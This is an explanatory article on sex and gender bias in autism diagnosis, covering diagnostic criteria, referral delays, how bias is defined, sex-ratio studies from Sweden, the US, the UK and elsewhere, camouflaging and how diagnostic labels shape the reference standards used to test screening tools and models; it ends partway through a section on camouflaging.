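# Gender and racial bias in autism diagnosis and in the datasets used to automate it

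## What an autism diagnosis is and when it is biased

Autism, or autism spectrum disorder, is a condition of brain development that begins in early life and affects how people communicate, relate to others and perceive the world. Clinicians diagnose it by observing behaviour and asking about it. They recognise it later or less often in some groups of children than in others. The best-known gap is between boys and girls, but researchers have also found gaps by race, ethnicity, income and place. A gap may exist because autism really is more common in one group, or because autistic children in the other are going undiagnosed. These explanations are hard to tell apart, and the distinction matters more now that developers train computer programs to detect autism, because the programs learn from data on children whom clinicians have already diagnosed.

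### The criteria

No blood test, brain scan or genetic marker can confirm autism. Clinicians compare a child's behaviour with a written list of criteria, most often the one in DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, these criteria fall into two groups. The first requires persistent difficulty in all three areas of social communication: the give and take of conversation and feeling, nonverbal communication such as eye contact and gesture, and making and understanding relationships. The second requires at least two of four types of restricted and repetitive behaviour: repetitive movements or speech, insistence on sameness, unusually intense interests, and unusual reactions to sound, touch, pain or other sensations. Eleven combinations meet this second requirement, and two children with the same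 diagnosis may have no type of repetitive behaviour in common.

The signs must also go back to early childhood, interfere with daily life and not be better explained by another diagnosis, according to AboutKidsHealth's *Autism spectrum disorder (ASD)*, a Canadian guide for families. Many people have some autistic traits without meeting these conditions. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism* (2026), the final report of an inquiry for England, bases the distinction on how severe and persistent the traits are and how they affect a person's functioning.

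None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. A clinician has to judge whether an interest is abnormally intense, or whether a child's trouble with friends goes beyond shyness. Clinicians can honestly disagree about this, and their expectations about how a certain kind of child ought to behave can influence their judgment.

### From a parent's worry to a judgement

The process usually starts when a parent or nursery teacher notices that a child does not speak, play or respond as other children do. In the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics also recommends screening every child for autism at 18 and 24 months, even if nobody is worried, according to CDC's *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Britain has no universal screening programme, so more depends there on somebody raising a concern. A common screening tool for toddlers is the M-CHAT (Modified Checklist for Autism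 in Toddlers), a short questionnaire for parents. A positive result means only that a specialist should look more closely.

Children who may be autistic often don't get a specialist evaluation. Kurmashev and Karaieva (2026), in *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway for children*, collected studies of where children drop out between first concern and diagnosis. In one American study, doctors referred only 31% of the children who screened positive for autism to a specialist, although 18% of those who screened positive later received an autism diagnosis and 59% a different neurodevelopmental one. In another study, 40.2% of children who screened positive got at least one of the referrals that guidelines recommend, and 3.7% got all of them. Delays can also begin earlier, when a parent first raises a concern. In national survey data on 1,420 autistic American children, a reassuring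 or passive reply from the doctor was associated with a longer wait for diagnosis.

Families who do get a referral often wait months for an assessment. The National Autistic Society's *Autism assessment waiting times* (2026) counted 294,792 people in England with an open referral for suspected autism in June 2026. This is an undercount because one provider, which had 22,900 open referrals in May, sent no data for June (NHS Digital, 2026). The May total was 310,794. Official guidance in England recommends an assessment within 13 weeks, but NHS Digital found that 89.7% of the referrals open in March had already lasted at least that long. In the United States, a 2025 survey of specialist centres, cited in *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism*, found that nearly two-thirds had waits of more than four months, and about 15% had waits of over a year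 or had closed their waiting lists.

At the end of the queue a specialist or a team takes the child's history and observes the child. Several instruments give this work some structure:

- The SRS, or Social Responsiveness Scale, is a questionnaire in which parents or teachers rate autistic traits.
- The ADI-R, or Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised, is a structured interview with a parent about the child's development, and takes between an hour and a half and two and a half hours.
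- The ADOS-2, or Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, second edition, is a session of play and conversation that a trained examiner scores.

Researchers dispute whether such instruments measure all groups of children alike. In either case, the CDC advises against basing a diagnosis on any single instrument. In the last step, an expert judges all the information the team has gathered.

### What counts as bias

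An autism diagnosis is a clinician's recorded judgement that a child meets the criteria. This is separate from whether the child is autistic, and a child can be autistic for years before being diagnosed. Diagnosis is biased when children with the same traits have different chances of being diagnosed because of the group they belong to. A group is underdiagnosed when its autistic children go without a diagnosis more often than autistic children with the same traits in another group.

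Let P(D | t, g) be the probability that a child with traits t in group g has a diagnosis. Diagnosis is unbiased between groups a and b if P(D | t, a) = P(D | t, b) at every level of t. A group's diagnosis rate is the average of P(D | t, g) over all the children in the group, so it depends on how many of them have strong traits as well as on how clinicians treat each child. A difference in rates between groups may therefore come from a difference in traits or in how clinicians treat the children.

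The probabilities can differ even if nobody in the process is prejudiced, for example because more parents in one group read the language of the screening form badly or live two hours from the clinic by bus. Small differences at each step also multiply. Suppose diagnosis requires four steps (concern, screening, referral and assessment), and autistic children in one group pass each step 90% of the time and those in another group 80%. About 66% of the first group would be diagnosed, compared with 41% of the second.

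Equal diagnosis rates can hide bias. Suppose two groups of 1,000 children each have 20 correct diagnoses, a rate of 2%, but the first group has 40 autistic children and the second has 20. Then half of the autistic children in the first group are diagnosed, compared with all of those in the second. If the autistic children in both groups have comparable traits, this difference is bias. But the 20 undiagnosed children might all have milder traits that clinicians would also have passed over in the second group. In that case there would be no bias between the groups, although such a high threshold might serve both badly.

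Diagnosis rates can also differ when clinicians treat two groups alike. If one group has 40 autistic children and 20 diagnoses, and another of the same size has 20 autistic children and 10 diagnoses, the first group's diagnosis rate is double the second's. Clinicians diagnose half the autistic children in each group and miss the other half, so they are treating the groups alike if the children's traits are comparable.

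Whether a diagnosis is biased can depend on whether "the same traits" means the same visible behaviour or the same underlying difficulties. Some autistic people hide or compensate for their traits in company, which researchers call camouflaging or masking. A girl who has learned to force eye contact may look, during an appointment, like a girl who finds it easy. A clinician who doesn't diagnose her has treated her like others who behave as she does, but has missed her underlying difficulties. Defining traits as underlying difficulties fits the criteria better, since the current edition of the manual allows for signs that learned strategies conceal later in life. It also makes bias much harder to prove, because an investigator has to measure something that the child may be hiding.

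Late diagnosis also complicates the count. Kurmashev and Karaieva cite a worldwide average age at diagnosis of about five years, and an average delay of 26.9 months between a first developmental screen and the diagnosis in a large American network. If clinicians diagnose one group at four and an otherwise identical group at six, a count of five-year-olds will show a large gap that is absent from a count of ten-year-olds. The later group will still have lost two years of possible support. An investigator who sees a gap at one age therefore cannot tell whether the undiagnosed children will be diagnosed later or never.

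Other children are diagnosed with a different condition. The interim report of the English inquiry, also titled *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism*, defines misdiagnosis as recognising a difficulty but attributing it to the wrong condition. Misdiagnosis can cause underdiagnosis, as an autistic child's health record may then list anxiety or attention problems but not autism. However, a second diagnosis is not necessarily a mistake, because autism often occurs with other conditions.

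Bias can also lead to overdiagnosis, which the reviewers define as a diagnosis where the level of difficulty may not call for a formal label, or where the label adds no clear benefit. If clinicians diagnose boys with mild traits but not girls with equally mild traits, the gap is real and unfair by the definition above, but the clinicians may have misjudged the boys rather than the girls. Equal treatment could then mean fewer diagnoses for boys, more for girls, or some of both.

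According to the interim report, new autism diagnoses in English general practice records rose from 12 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 80 in 2017. English surveys that look for autism among adults, diagnosed or not, put its prevalence at 1.0% in 2007, 0.7% in 2014 and 0.9% in 2023 to 2024. Clinicians may have been diagnosing more of the autistic people they used to miss, or applying a looser standard. Either could produce this pattern, so the totals cannot show which happened. The reviewers' final report did not settle the question. Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis* quotes them as writing that they "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale", while warning that the risk has grown.

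### Sex and gender in the records

In most of this research, sex means the sex recorded at birth. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being male, female or something else, and gender more broadly includes what parents, teachers and doctors expect of girls and boys. The distinction matters when explaining any gap in diagnosis between girls and boys, because biology might make autism rarer in girls and expectations might make it harder to notice in them.

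Most studies record sex, usually as a single field with two values. Reporting is inconsistent even in research on gender diversity in autism. *Research methods at the intersection of gender diversity and autism*, a review of such studies, found that 83% gave participants' sex assigned at birth and 63% fully reported their current gender. A second review, *Gender Diversity, Gender Dysphoria/Incongruence, and the Intersection with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, found that only half of its studies reported both. The official waiting-time figures for England, *Autism Statistics, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), break referrals down by "gender", but a field's name doesn't reliably show whether it records sex or gender.

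Most children's gender identity matches their assigned sex, but this is less common among autistic people. *Gender identity, sexual orientation and adverse sexual experiences in autistic females* cites studies in which 5.4 to 7.2% of autistic young people reported a gender identity different from their assigned sex, against 0.7 to 5% in comparison groups of various ages. The "girls" in a typical autism dataset are thus children whom someone recorded as female, and the dataset alone is not enough to separate the effects of their biology from the effects of how adults treat them.

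### Labels, reference standards and scores

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The examples form its training set. For autism, they might be home videos, questionnaire answers or health records, one for each child. Each example has a label, "autistic" or "not autistic", which the model learns to reproduce. Developers then test the model on other children by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the judgement they accept as correct, which is usually an expert diagnosis. They often take the training labels and the reference standard from the same kind of clinical record.

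The comparison gives four basic measures, which apply to a questionnaire, an ADOS-2 score or a model. Here are invented results for 100 children at a clinic, 20 of them autistic.

| | Autistic | Not autistic | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Test flags the child | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Test clears the child | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of autistic children the test flags (15 of 20, or 75%). Specificity is the share of non-autistic children it clears (72 of 80, or 90%). A parent who wants to know how far to believe a result needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who are autistic (15 of 23, or 65%), and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared children who are not autistic (72 of 77, or 94%).

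Predictive values depend heavily on how common autism is among the people tested. If 1,000 children from the general population take the same test, and 20 of them are autistic, it will flag 15 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. Its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, but its positive predictive value has fallen to 13%. A test with the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups will therefore have different predictive values if autism is more common in one.

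Kurmashev and Karaieva report a study of routine screening in 25,999 American toddlers, in which the M-CHAT with its follow-up interview had a sensitivity of 38.8% and a positive predictive value of 14.6%. An Australian programme, in which trained staff watched for early signs of autism at repeated check-ups between 12 and 24 months, had a much higher positive predictive value of 82.6%, with a specificity of 99.6% and a negative predictive value of 98.7%. Its sensitivity was 61.5%, rising to an estimated 96.1% when staff checked the children again at three and a half years.

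All four measures are calculated as if the reference standard were right. In the American study the standard was a later autism diagnosis, so an autistic child who was never diagnosed counted as not autistic, and if the questionnaire cleared her, that counted as a correct result. Suppose the clinic's experts had missed four of the 20 autistic children in the table, all among the five the test cleared. The first column would then hold 16 children, 15 of them flagged, and the test's sensitivity would be 94% instead of 75%.

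## How many more boys than girls are diagnosed

Researchers usually estimate that about four boys or men are diagnosed with autism for every girl or woman, a sex ratio of 4:1. The imbalance goes back to the first case reports, in which Leo Kanner described eight boys and three girls, and Hans Asperger described four boys and no girls, according to *A Behavioral Comparison of Male and Female Adults with High Functioning Autism*. The 4:1 ratio is an average, and published estimates range from 2:1 to 7:1, according to the review *Sex and gender differences in autism spectrum disorder*, partly because researchers find autistic people in different ways. The ratio also depends on the ages of the people counted and the year they were counted.

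### Counting diagnoses or examining children

In 2017 Loomes and colleagues pooled 54 studies of how common autism is and found an overall ratio of 4.2 boys to every girl, according to *Autism’s sex ratio, explained*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. In 34 of the studies, researchers counted existing diagnoses by checking medical or school records or telephoning parents. In the other 20, they evaluated the children themselves. The Transmitter's *Estimate of autism’s sex ratio reaches new low* reports a ratio of about 4.6:1 where researchers counted diagnoses and 3.25:1 where they evaluated children.

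The gap between these figures gives a rough measure of underdiagnosis. If every diagnosis is correct, then

diagnosed ratio = true ratio × (s_b / s_g),

where s_b and s_g are the shares of autistic boys and autistic girls who have a diagnosis. With a true ratio of 3.25 and a diagnosed ratio of 4.6, s_b / s_g is about 1.4. An autistic girl would then be about 30% less likely than an autistic boy to have a diagnosis. William Mandy, who led the study, considered the drop the best evidence yet of diagnostic bias.

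The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The two sets of studies covered different populations, so method may not explain the whole gap. But the questionnaires and observation scales researchers use to examine children may pick up girls' traits less well, in which case 3.25:1 is too high. Most of the imbalance remained even when researchers examined children for autism.

The CDC's monitoring of American eight-year-olds falls between the two methods. Clinicians read health and school records and count every child whose recorded behaviour meets the criteria, with or without a diagnosis. Furnier, Gangnon and Durkin (2025), in *Trends Over Time in the Prevalence of Autism*, analysed 24,669 children counted this way between 2000 and 2016. In that period the prevalence of autism with mild or no significant difficulties in everyday skills rose from 5.1 to 17.6 per 1,000, while autism with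 moderate to profound difficulties became slightly rarer. Girls' share of the counted children did not rise, although they might be expected to benefit most when clinicians start to notice milder autism. Boys made up 79% of the counted children in 2000 and between 81% and 84% in every later survey year.

This is evidence against the idea that girls were simply the mild cases, but the clinicians could only assess behaviour that a teacher or doctor had written down, so they would have missed girls whose traits worried nobody. The participating states also changed from year to year. *Expanding Understanding of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Girls and Women* reports a lower ratio, 3.4:1, in the CDC's 2022 count.

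McCrossin (2022), in *Finding the True Number of Females with Autistic Spectrum Disorder*, estimated that the true male-to-female ratio is 3:4, with more autistic girls than boys. The estimate used clinical data on 1,711 children and accounted for estimated bias at initial recognition and at diagnosis. It also implied that 80% of autistic girls are still undiagnosed at 18. But the clinical data came from a single dataset, and the number of girls missing from it was modelled.

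### The Swedish birth cohort

*Time trends in the male to female ratio for autism incidence* (Fyfe, Winell and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies of how the ratio changes with age. It used national registers to follow 2,756,779 children (HealthDay, *Male to female ratio for autism has decreased over time*, 2026) born in Sweden between 1985 and 2020. By the end of 2022, when the oldest were 37, 78,522 of them (2.8%) had an autism diagnosis.

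Boys and girls differed more in when they were diagnosed than in how many eventually were. According to BMJ Group's *Study raises questions around why female individuals are diagnosed later than males*, new diagnoses peaked among males at ages 10 to 14, at 645.5 per 100,000 person-years (that is, for every 100,000 boys followed for one year), and among females at ages 15 to 19, at 602.6.

Among children diagnosed before age ten, there were three boys for every girl. By age 20, the cumulative ratio, which includes everyone diagnosed up to that age, was 1.2:1 in 2022. The researchers projected that it would reach 1:1 by 2024, according to Medical Dialogues' *Autism Diagnosis Rates Nearly Equal Between Males and Females by Early Adulthood*. Psychiatric News Alert's *Is Autism a Predominantly Male Disorder?* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.6:1 across the whole cohort. This ratio is higher partly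 because the cohort includes many children who have not yet reached the age at which girls catch up.

The ten-year-olds and 20-year-olds of 2022 were born a decade apart, and nobody yet knows what the male-to-female ratio will be when those ten-year-olds turn 20.

A national register has a big advantage over a clinic sample because it includes nearly everyone and families don't choose whether to take part. However, the researchers left out anyone whose parents were born outside Sweden (The Transmitter, *Sex bias in autism drops as age at diagnosis rises*), so the results may not apply to immigrant families. Diagnosis dates are also less reliable for the oldest people, because Sweden's patient register has covered outpatient specialist care only since 2001. A diagnosis made at an outpatient clinic in 1995 could appear in it years late or not at all. This doesn't affect people who turned 20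 in 2022, because they were born in about 2002.

### Other countries

American ratios have fallen too, but from a higher level and not as far. *Autism Diagnosis Among US Children and Adults, 2011-2022* (Grosvenor, Croen and colleagues, 2024) used records from 12 sites in a network of health systems, covering more than nine million people a year. Between 2011 and 2022 the share of girls with a recorded diagnosis rose by 305%, against 185% for boys. The researchers counted people with at least one autism code in their records in a given year, so they couldn't tell when each person was first diagnosed. A man diagnosed at five whose doctors no longer record his autism would be missing from the adult figures.

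*Autism Spectrum Disorder Incidence by Age and Sex* (Messias, Casanova and colleagues, July 2026) examines first recorded diagnoses in another large American health system from 2016 to 2024. Its main finding is that diagnoses among girls and women are rising (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Autism diagnoses among girls and women are rising, new study finds*, 2026). Diagnoses also rose sharply after the COVID-19 pandemic began, but this does not necessarily mean that autism itself became more common, as Öz points out in *Autism Diagnoses Spiked After COVID-19* (2026).

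The most detailed recent figures for adults come from *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010* (Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2026), which compares British general practice records with Swedish registers. *Trends and incidence rates of neurodevelopmental disorders in Danish children and adolescents* covers Danish children over a long period, and *Evidence of increasing recorded diagnosis of autism spectrum disorders in Wales, UK* does the same for the Welsh population. The Danish and Welsh ratios below are calculated from the published rates for each sex.

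| Who is counted | Earlier sex ratio | Later sex ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children with a diagnosis | 4.29 (2011) | 3.01 (2022) | Grosvenor and colleagues |
| US adults with a diagnosis | 3.45 (2011) | 2.60 (2022) | Grosvenor and colleagues |
| UK adults with a diagnosis | 4.1 (2010) | 2.2 (2023) | Sadik and colleagues |
| Swedish adults with a diagnosis | 1.9 (2010) | 1.6 (2021) | Sadik and colleagues |
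| Welsh people of all ages with a diagnosis | 5.8 (2001) | 3.7 (2016) | *Evidence of increasing recorded diagnosis of autism spectrum disorders in Wales, UK* |
| Danish under-18s newly diagnosed | 4.1 (2000) | 1.5 (2024) | *Trends and incidence rates of neurodevelopmental disorders in Danish children and adolescents* |

The Danish row counts only new diagnoses, while the others include people diagnosed years earlier. A change in clinical practice affects new diagnoses first and takes decades to change the makeup of the whole diagnosed population. In the UK in 2023, women received 10.2 new diagnoses per 10,000 person-years and men 6.7, but twice as many men as women already had a diagnosis. By 2021, new adult diagnoses in Sweden were also more frequent in women, at 9.4 against 8.0 for men.

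The Italian region of Lombardy looks like an exception. *Still too much delay in recognition of autism spectrum disorder* reports a ratio of 3.35:1 among children born there in 2000 and 6:1 among those born in 2010. But the records ended in 2020, when the older group was about 20 and the younger only about ten. If girls in Lombardy also receive diagnoses later than boys, the younger group would have a higher ratio even if nothing had changed between the two. Comparing Lombardy with Sweden at the same age is more informative. At about 20, the Lombardy group still had more than three diagnosed boys for each girl, while the Swedish ratio was nearly even. Clinicians in Lombardy had diagnosed only 0.61% of the children in the study, so a near-even ratio may be particular to countries that diagnose many more people.

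### How many years later

Sex ratios show that girls are diagnosed later, but they don't measure the delay for a given person. Public Health Post's *The Cost of Diagnostic Delay in Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes a study by Goldie McQuaid and colleagues of 1,987 autistic people in three groups: young people recruited for research, children and young adults evaluated at a clinic, and adults from the community. In the clinic group, people recorded as female at birth were diagnosed 1.3 years later than those recorded as male, and gender-diverse patients were diagnosed nearly 5.7 years later than patients whose gender identity matched their recorded sex. In the community group, people recorded as female at birth were diagnosed 5.8 years later than those recorded as male. The research group showed no such differences.

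Public Health Post attributes the lack of a gap in the research group to standardised diagnostic criteria, which may have left less room for gender bias. The way participants were selected could also explain it, because a study that recruits autistic children can't include a girl who won't be diagnosed until she is 30, whereas a sample of adults can include women diagnosed at that age. The community adults also grew up when clinicians diagnosed fewer girls, so 5.8 years may overstate the delay girls face today.

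Some of the 5.7-year delay for gender-diverse patients could come from when clinics ask about gender, rather than from clinicians overlooking gender-diverse children. A teenager can describe a gender identity that a four-year-old can't, so if clinics ask at the evaluation, patients who come late will be more likely to be recorded as gender-diverse. None of these averages includes autistic people who never receive a diagnosis.

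### Following children from infancy

To find out whether clinicians miss autistic traits in girls, researchers have to measure the traits without waiting for a diagnosis. Casey Burrows and colleagues did this in 2022 with 377 younger siblings of autistic children, as The Transmitter's *Autism's sex bias disappears after tracking trajectories* reports. About 20% of such siblings are diagnosed with autism, compared with 1 to 2% of children generally, so even a fairly small study will include many autistic children. The researchers also enrolled the siblings before any referral, so they didn't rely on parents and doctors to notice which children might be autistic.

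The team assessed the children four times between the ages of six months and five years, first with an observation scale for infants and later with the ADOS. At age two they diagnosed 86 children, 66 boys and 20 girls, a ratio of 3.3:1. They then checked whether each item on the scales measured the same thing in both sexes, and found that some did not. For example, how often a child tried to draw another person's attention to something was a weaker guide to a girl's social communication than to a boy's. Adding up such items can give different scores to a boy and a girl with the same underlying difficulties.

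After correcting for these differences, the researchers sorted the children into four groups by how their traits developed over time. Each group had nearly equal numbers of boys and girls.

Children can belong to a group with marked traits without meeting the diagnostic criteria, so this finding does not prove that autism is equally common in both sexes, although some commentators have taken it as proof. *Researchers Discover Solutions to Gender Bias in Autism Diagnoses*, by Dodge, quotes the paper's title, which refers to an equal ratio of "autism spectrum disorder associated impairment". Diana Schendel, an autism researcher outside the team, noted that this was just one sample. The ratio of autistic sons to autistic daughters may be different in families that already have an autistic child. Catherine Lord, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought it more important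 to see how the children fare later than to remove the sex difference statistically. Even so, the study provides better evidence than the registers do that many girls have unrecognised traits before they start school.

### Were the girls missed?

Several specialists in Science Media Centre Spain's *The incidence of autism is similar in boys and girls* (2026) interpreted the Swedish figures to mean that a girl diagnosed at 16 was autistic at six and that nobody noticed. The psychologist Rachel Moseley saw the figures as support for the view that many autistic women are undiagnosed. In an editorial published with the study, the patient advocate Anne Cary added that many women are first misdiagnosed with a mood or personality disorder. Laura Hull, who researches autism at the University of Bristol, was more cautious, pointing out that the researchers knew when each person was diagnosed but not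 why.

Another possibility is that the girls' difficulties became pronounced only in adolescence. Fyfe suggested that social relationships become much more complex at that age. A girl might have coped at primary school because little was asked of her, or because she was camouflaging. Clinicians missed a diagnosis only if she already met the criteria at six and hid her traits. Camouflaging and later emergence would both produce the same late rise in diagnoses, as *Is Oxidative Stress a Shared Mechanism Linking Autism Regression, Late Diagnosis* acknowledges, although its hypothesis favours later emergence. Burrows's results count against later emergence as a full explanation, since many of the girls in that study had marked traits by age five.

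Early-diagnosed and late-diagnosed autism differ genetically, which raises the question of whether this is really a difference between boys and girls. According to Dolan (2026), in *Autism in boys and girls looks genetically similar*, a new study suggests that the sexes are genetically similar in early-diagnosed autism, but the question remains open for late-diagnosed autism. If late-diagnosed autism is partly a different condition, a girl diagnosed at 16 may never have resembled the boys diagnosed at five.

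Changes in the diagnostic criteria could also have lowered the ratio. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Autism Really a Male Dominated Condition?*, the main diagnostic manuals broadened their definitions in the early 1990s to include people with fewer symptoms. DSM-5 later merged several diagnoses, including Asperger's syndrome, into one. Sven Sandin, who worked on the Swedish study, said such changes don't appear to fully explain the shift.

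A looser diagnostic standard alone is unlikely to explain a ratio as low as 1.2:1. Suppose, as a simple model, that autistic traits follow a bell curve of the same width in both sexes, with a slightly higher average for boys, and that clinicians diagnose 1.5% of boys and 0.5% of girls, a ratio of 3:1. If they lower the threshold equally for everyone until 4% of all children have a diagnosis, the ratio falls only to about 2.4:1. For it to fall further to 1.2:1, something would have to change specifically for girls. Clinicians might have become better at recognising autism in girls, or they might have begun to diagnose it in girls who don't have it.

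Sadik and colleagues consider overdiagnosis a real risk. They found that 4.1% of 16- to 20-year-olds in both the UK and Sweden had an autism diagnosis, about four times the rate found in population surveys. In the UK, the share of newly diagnosed adults with a history of anxiety rose from 28.7% to 58.3% between 2010 and 2023. Some clinicians may be mistaking social anxiety or another mental health problem for autism, but the trend would also appear if more autistic women were being diagnosed after first being misdiagnosed with anxiety. Anxiety also became more common in the records of adults without autism, rising from 8.2% to 21.9%.

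The Swedish data are hard to reconcile with a true ratio of three autistic boys to every autistic girl, but not with a smaller male excess. At age 20, there are 100 diagnosed girls for every 120 diagnosed boys. If the true ratio were 3:1, clinicians found the same share of each sex, and all the boys' diagnoses were correct, there should be only 40 diagnosed girls, so 60 of the 100 girls' diagnoses would have to be wrong. Under the same assumptions, 40 would be wrong if the true ratio were 2:1, and 20 if it were 1.5:1. A 3:1 ratio would also be possible without any mistaken diagnoses, but only if clinicians were missing at least 60% of autistic boys.

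Some independent evidence supports a smaller excess of boys. Among autistic people with a low IQ, the ratio falls to about 2:1, according to *A Behavioral Comparison of Male and Female Adults with High Functioning Autism*. These people usually come to the attention of services early, and few of them could hide their difficulties, so fewer of the girls should go undiagnosed. If girls were as likely as boys to be autistic, the ratio in this group should be close to 1:1. The argument isn't conclusive, because autism with intellectual disability may have different causes from other autism, and clinicians may attribute a girl's autistic traits to her disability.

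Hull expects that the male-to-female ratio could keep falling, level off or rise again. Clinicians are now diagnosing women they missed in the past alongside today's teenagers, which temporarily raises the number of new female diagnoses. Once most of these women have been diagnosed, that number could drop.

More years of register data would show where the ratio of boys to girls settles, but not which girls were missed. The Swedish researchers had no data on how severe each person's autism was or which traits they had, and a register of diagnoses has no information about the traits of undiagnosed people. If two girls were diagnosed at 16, one with clear difficulties since nursery school and one whose anxiety a clinician mistook for autism, they would look the same in the register. To tell them apart, researchers would need assessments from early childhood and a careful re-examination in adolescence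 by someone who doesn't know the earlier results.

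## Whether autism looks different in girls

Clinicians who overlook a girl's autism until she is 16 may have been looking for the wrong signs. Many researchers think that autism takes a somewhat different form in girls, which they call the female autism phenotype or female presentation. *Sex Differences in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Napolitano, Schiavi and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a pattern of strengths and difficulties that fits poorly with a concept of autism based on males. The claim has several parts, any of which could be true without the others. Autistic girls are said to want friends more than autistic boys do, have more ordinary-looking interests, show less repetitive behaviour, hide their difficulties, and express distress as anxiety or an eating disorder.

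### Friendship and social interest

Among toddlers, autistic girls seem no more interested in people than autistic boys. In *Large-scale examination of early-age sex differences in neurotypical toddlers*, Nazari, Ramos Cabo and colleagues (2025) assessed 1,539 autistic toddlers in San Diego, 339 of them girls. About three-quarters of all the toddlers in the study came through a programme in which paediatricians screen every child at routine check-ups, so the sample depended less than most on somebody raising a concern. One test tracked how long toddlers looked at social images rather than geometric patterns. The 131 autistic girls who took it looked at the social images about as much as the 397 autistic boys. Autistic girls and boys also had similar scores on 17 of 18 other measures, including autistic traits and language, and the girls did better on the remaining one, everyday skills such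 as dressing and eating. But among typically developing toddlers, girls outperformed boys on ten of the 18 measures.

Differences appear by school age. *Barriers to Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis for Young Women and Girls*, a systematic review, describes a study by Dean of 73 children with an average age of nearly eight, including 24 autistic girls. Among both autistic and non-autistic children, girls spent more time than boys in joint activities with others. An autistic girl might therefore seem sociable next to an autistic boy but still be less sociable than other girls. Napolitano and colleagues cite evidence that other children tend to ignore autistic girls but reject autistic boys. A teacher is more likely to notice a boy being rejected than a girl being ignored.

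Autistic girls have trouble with friendship. *A comparison of the presentations of males and females with autism spectrum disorder* (Tsirgiotis, Young and Weber, 2023) examined the assessment reports of 222 children without intellectual disability at a private Australian clinic. Clinicians had diagnosed 156 of the children with autism, half of them girls. The other 66, including 20 girls, had many autistic traits but fell just short of a diagnosis. All but one of the 98 girls had at least some difficulty with relationships. Among boys, parents reported trouble making friends 48 percentage points more often in the diagnosed group than in the undiagnosed group. Among girls, the difference was only 18 points, partly because many undiagnosed girls had the same trouble.

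### Interests and repetitive behaviour

The evidence for a difference in interests is stronger. At the Australian clinic, 68% of diagnosed boys fully met the criterion for restricted interests, compared with 54% of diagnosed girls. Boys were more often preoccupied with vehicles and screens, and girls with people and crafts. A girl's fascination with a singer may look ordinary even if it is as intense as a boy's fascination with trains.

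Some interests were also more closely tied to a diagnosis in one sex. An intense interest in random objects was 29 percentage points more common in diagnosed than in undiagnosed boys, but equally common in diagnosed and undiagnosed girls. Clinicians may have judged the same interest differently in boys and girls, and they may have been right to if an interest that is unusual for a boy is common among girls. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the researchers examined 105 behaviours, had only 20 undiagnosed girls and used 80% intervals rather than the usual 95%.

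Studies disagree about whether girls show less repetitive behaviour overall. *Repetitive and restricted behaviors and interests in autism spectrum disorder* compares three studies of autistic people, with ages starting at 3 or 4 and ending at 18. Frazier studied 2,418 people, 304 of them female, and found fewer repetitive behaviours in females. Antezana studied 615 and found more compulsions, insistence on sameness and self-injury in girls, and more stereotyped behaviour in boys. Siracusano studied 210 and found no difference between the sexes.

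*Is There a Bias Towards Males in the Diagnosis of Autism?* (Cruz, Conde-Pumpido Zubizarreta and colleagues, 2024), the largest pooled comparison, combined 67 studies of 16,066 autistic people without intellectual disability, about a third of them female. It also found no significant sex difference in repetitive behaviour, either in examiners' observations or in parents' questionnaires.

Total scores can hide differences in the kind of behaviour. If girls have more rituals and boys flap their hands more, their totals may be the same. Tsirgiotis and colleagues found that boys more often repeated words and phrases, while girls more often invented words or put on accents. Invented words were most common among the undiagnosed girls, so clinicians may give this habit little weight.

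### Camouflaging

Camouflaging might explain why some girls show few signs of autism during an assessment. Laura Hull and colleagues divide it into three strategies. Compensation means working around a difficulty, for example by rehearsing a conversation. Masking means hiding a trait, such as an urge to rock back and forth. Assimilation means acting a part to blend in.

Researchers usually measure camouflaging with the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q). People rate 25 statements about their own behaviour from 1 to 7, for a total between 25 and 175. In one of the larger studies that Cruz and colleagues reviewed, 182 autistic women averaged 124 points and 108 autistic men averaged 110. Across ten studies with roughly 1,200 participants, females scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than males. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 62% of the females score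 above the average male.

That pooled figure may be inaccurate. In the published table, two of the ten studies have total scores identical to another study's scores on single parts of the questionnaire, which looks like a copying error. Those totals show almost no sex difference, so if they were also used in the calculation, the true difference could be larger.

None of the ten studies included children under 13, so they cannot show whether younger girls camouflage more than boys. Results for teenagers were mixed. In one study, 27 girls and 29 boys had nearly equal average camouflaging scores, at 103 and 101. In another, 23 girls averaged 106 and 55 boys averaged 97.

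The CAT-Q measures how much people think they camouflage, but not whether the camouflaging works. A common criticism is that it may partly measure social anxiety, since an anxious person who isn't autistic may also monitor their face and voice all the time. People also can't report strategies they don't notice themselves using, and someone who has read about masking may be quicker to recognise it in their own behaviour.

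The other method compares a person's inner traits with their outward behaviour. Researchers estimate the inner traits from self-ratings or tests of social understanding, and the outward behaviour from an examiner's observations. They put both on a common scale and calculate

camouflaging = inner traits − visible traits.

Lai studied 30 autistic men and 30 autistic women. The women reported more autistic traits than the men, scoring 37.5 against the men's 32.7 on a 50-point questionnaire. But examiners scored the women lower for social difficulties, with an average of 4.3 against 8.5 for the men.

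This gap reflects how well a woman camouflages rather than how hard she tries. A woman who tries hard to hide her traits and fails would have a high CAT-Q score but a small gap. A large gap can also arise because the examiner doesn't recognise how autism looks in women, or because the self-ratings partly reflect anxiety. The gap alone therefore can't prove that women score low in observations because they camouflage.

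Comparing reports from home and school gives some indirect evidence about children. Tsirgiotis and colleagues calculated the share of listed social behaviours that each source described as atypical.

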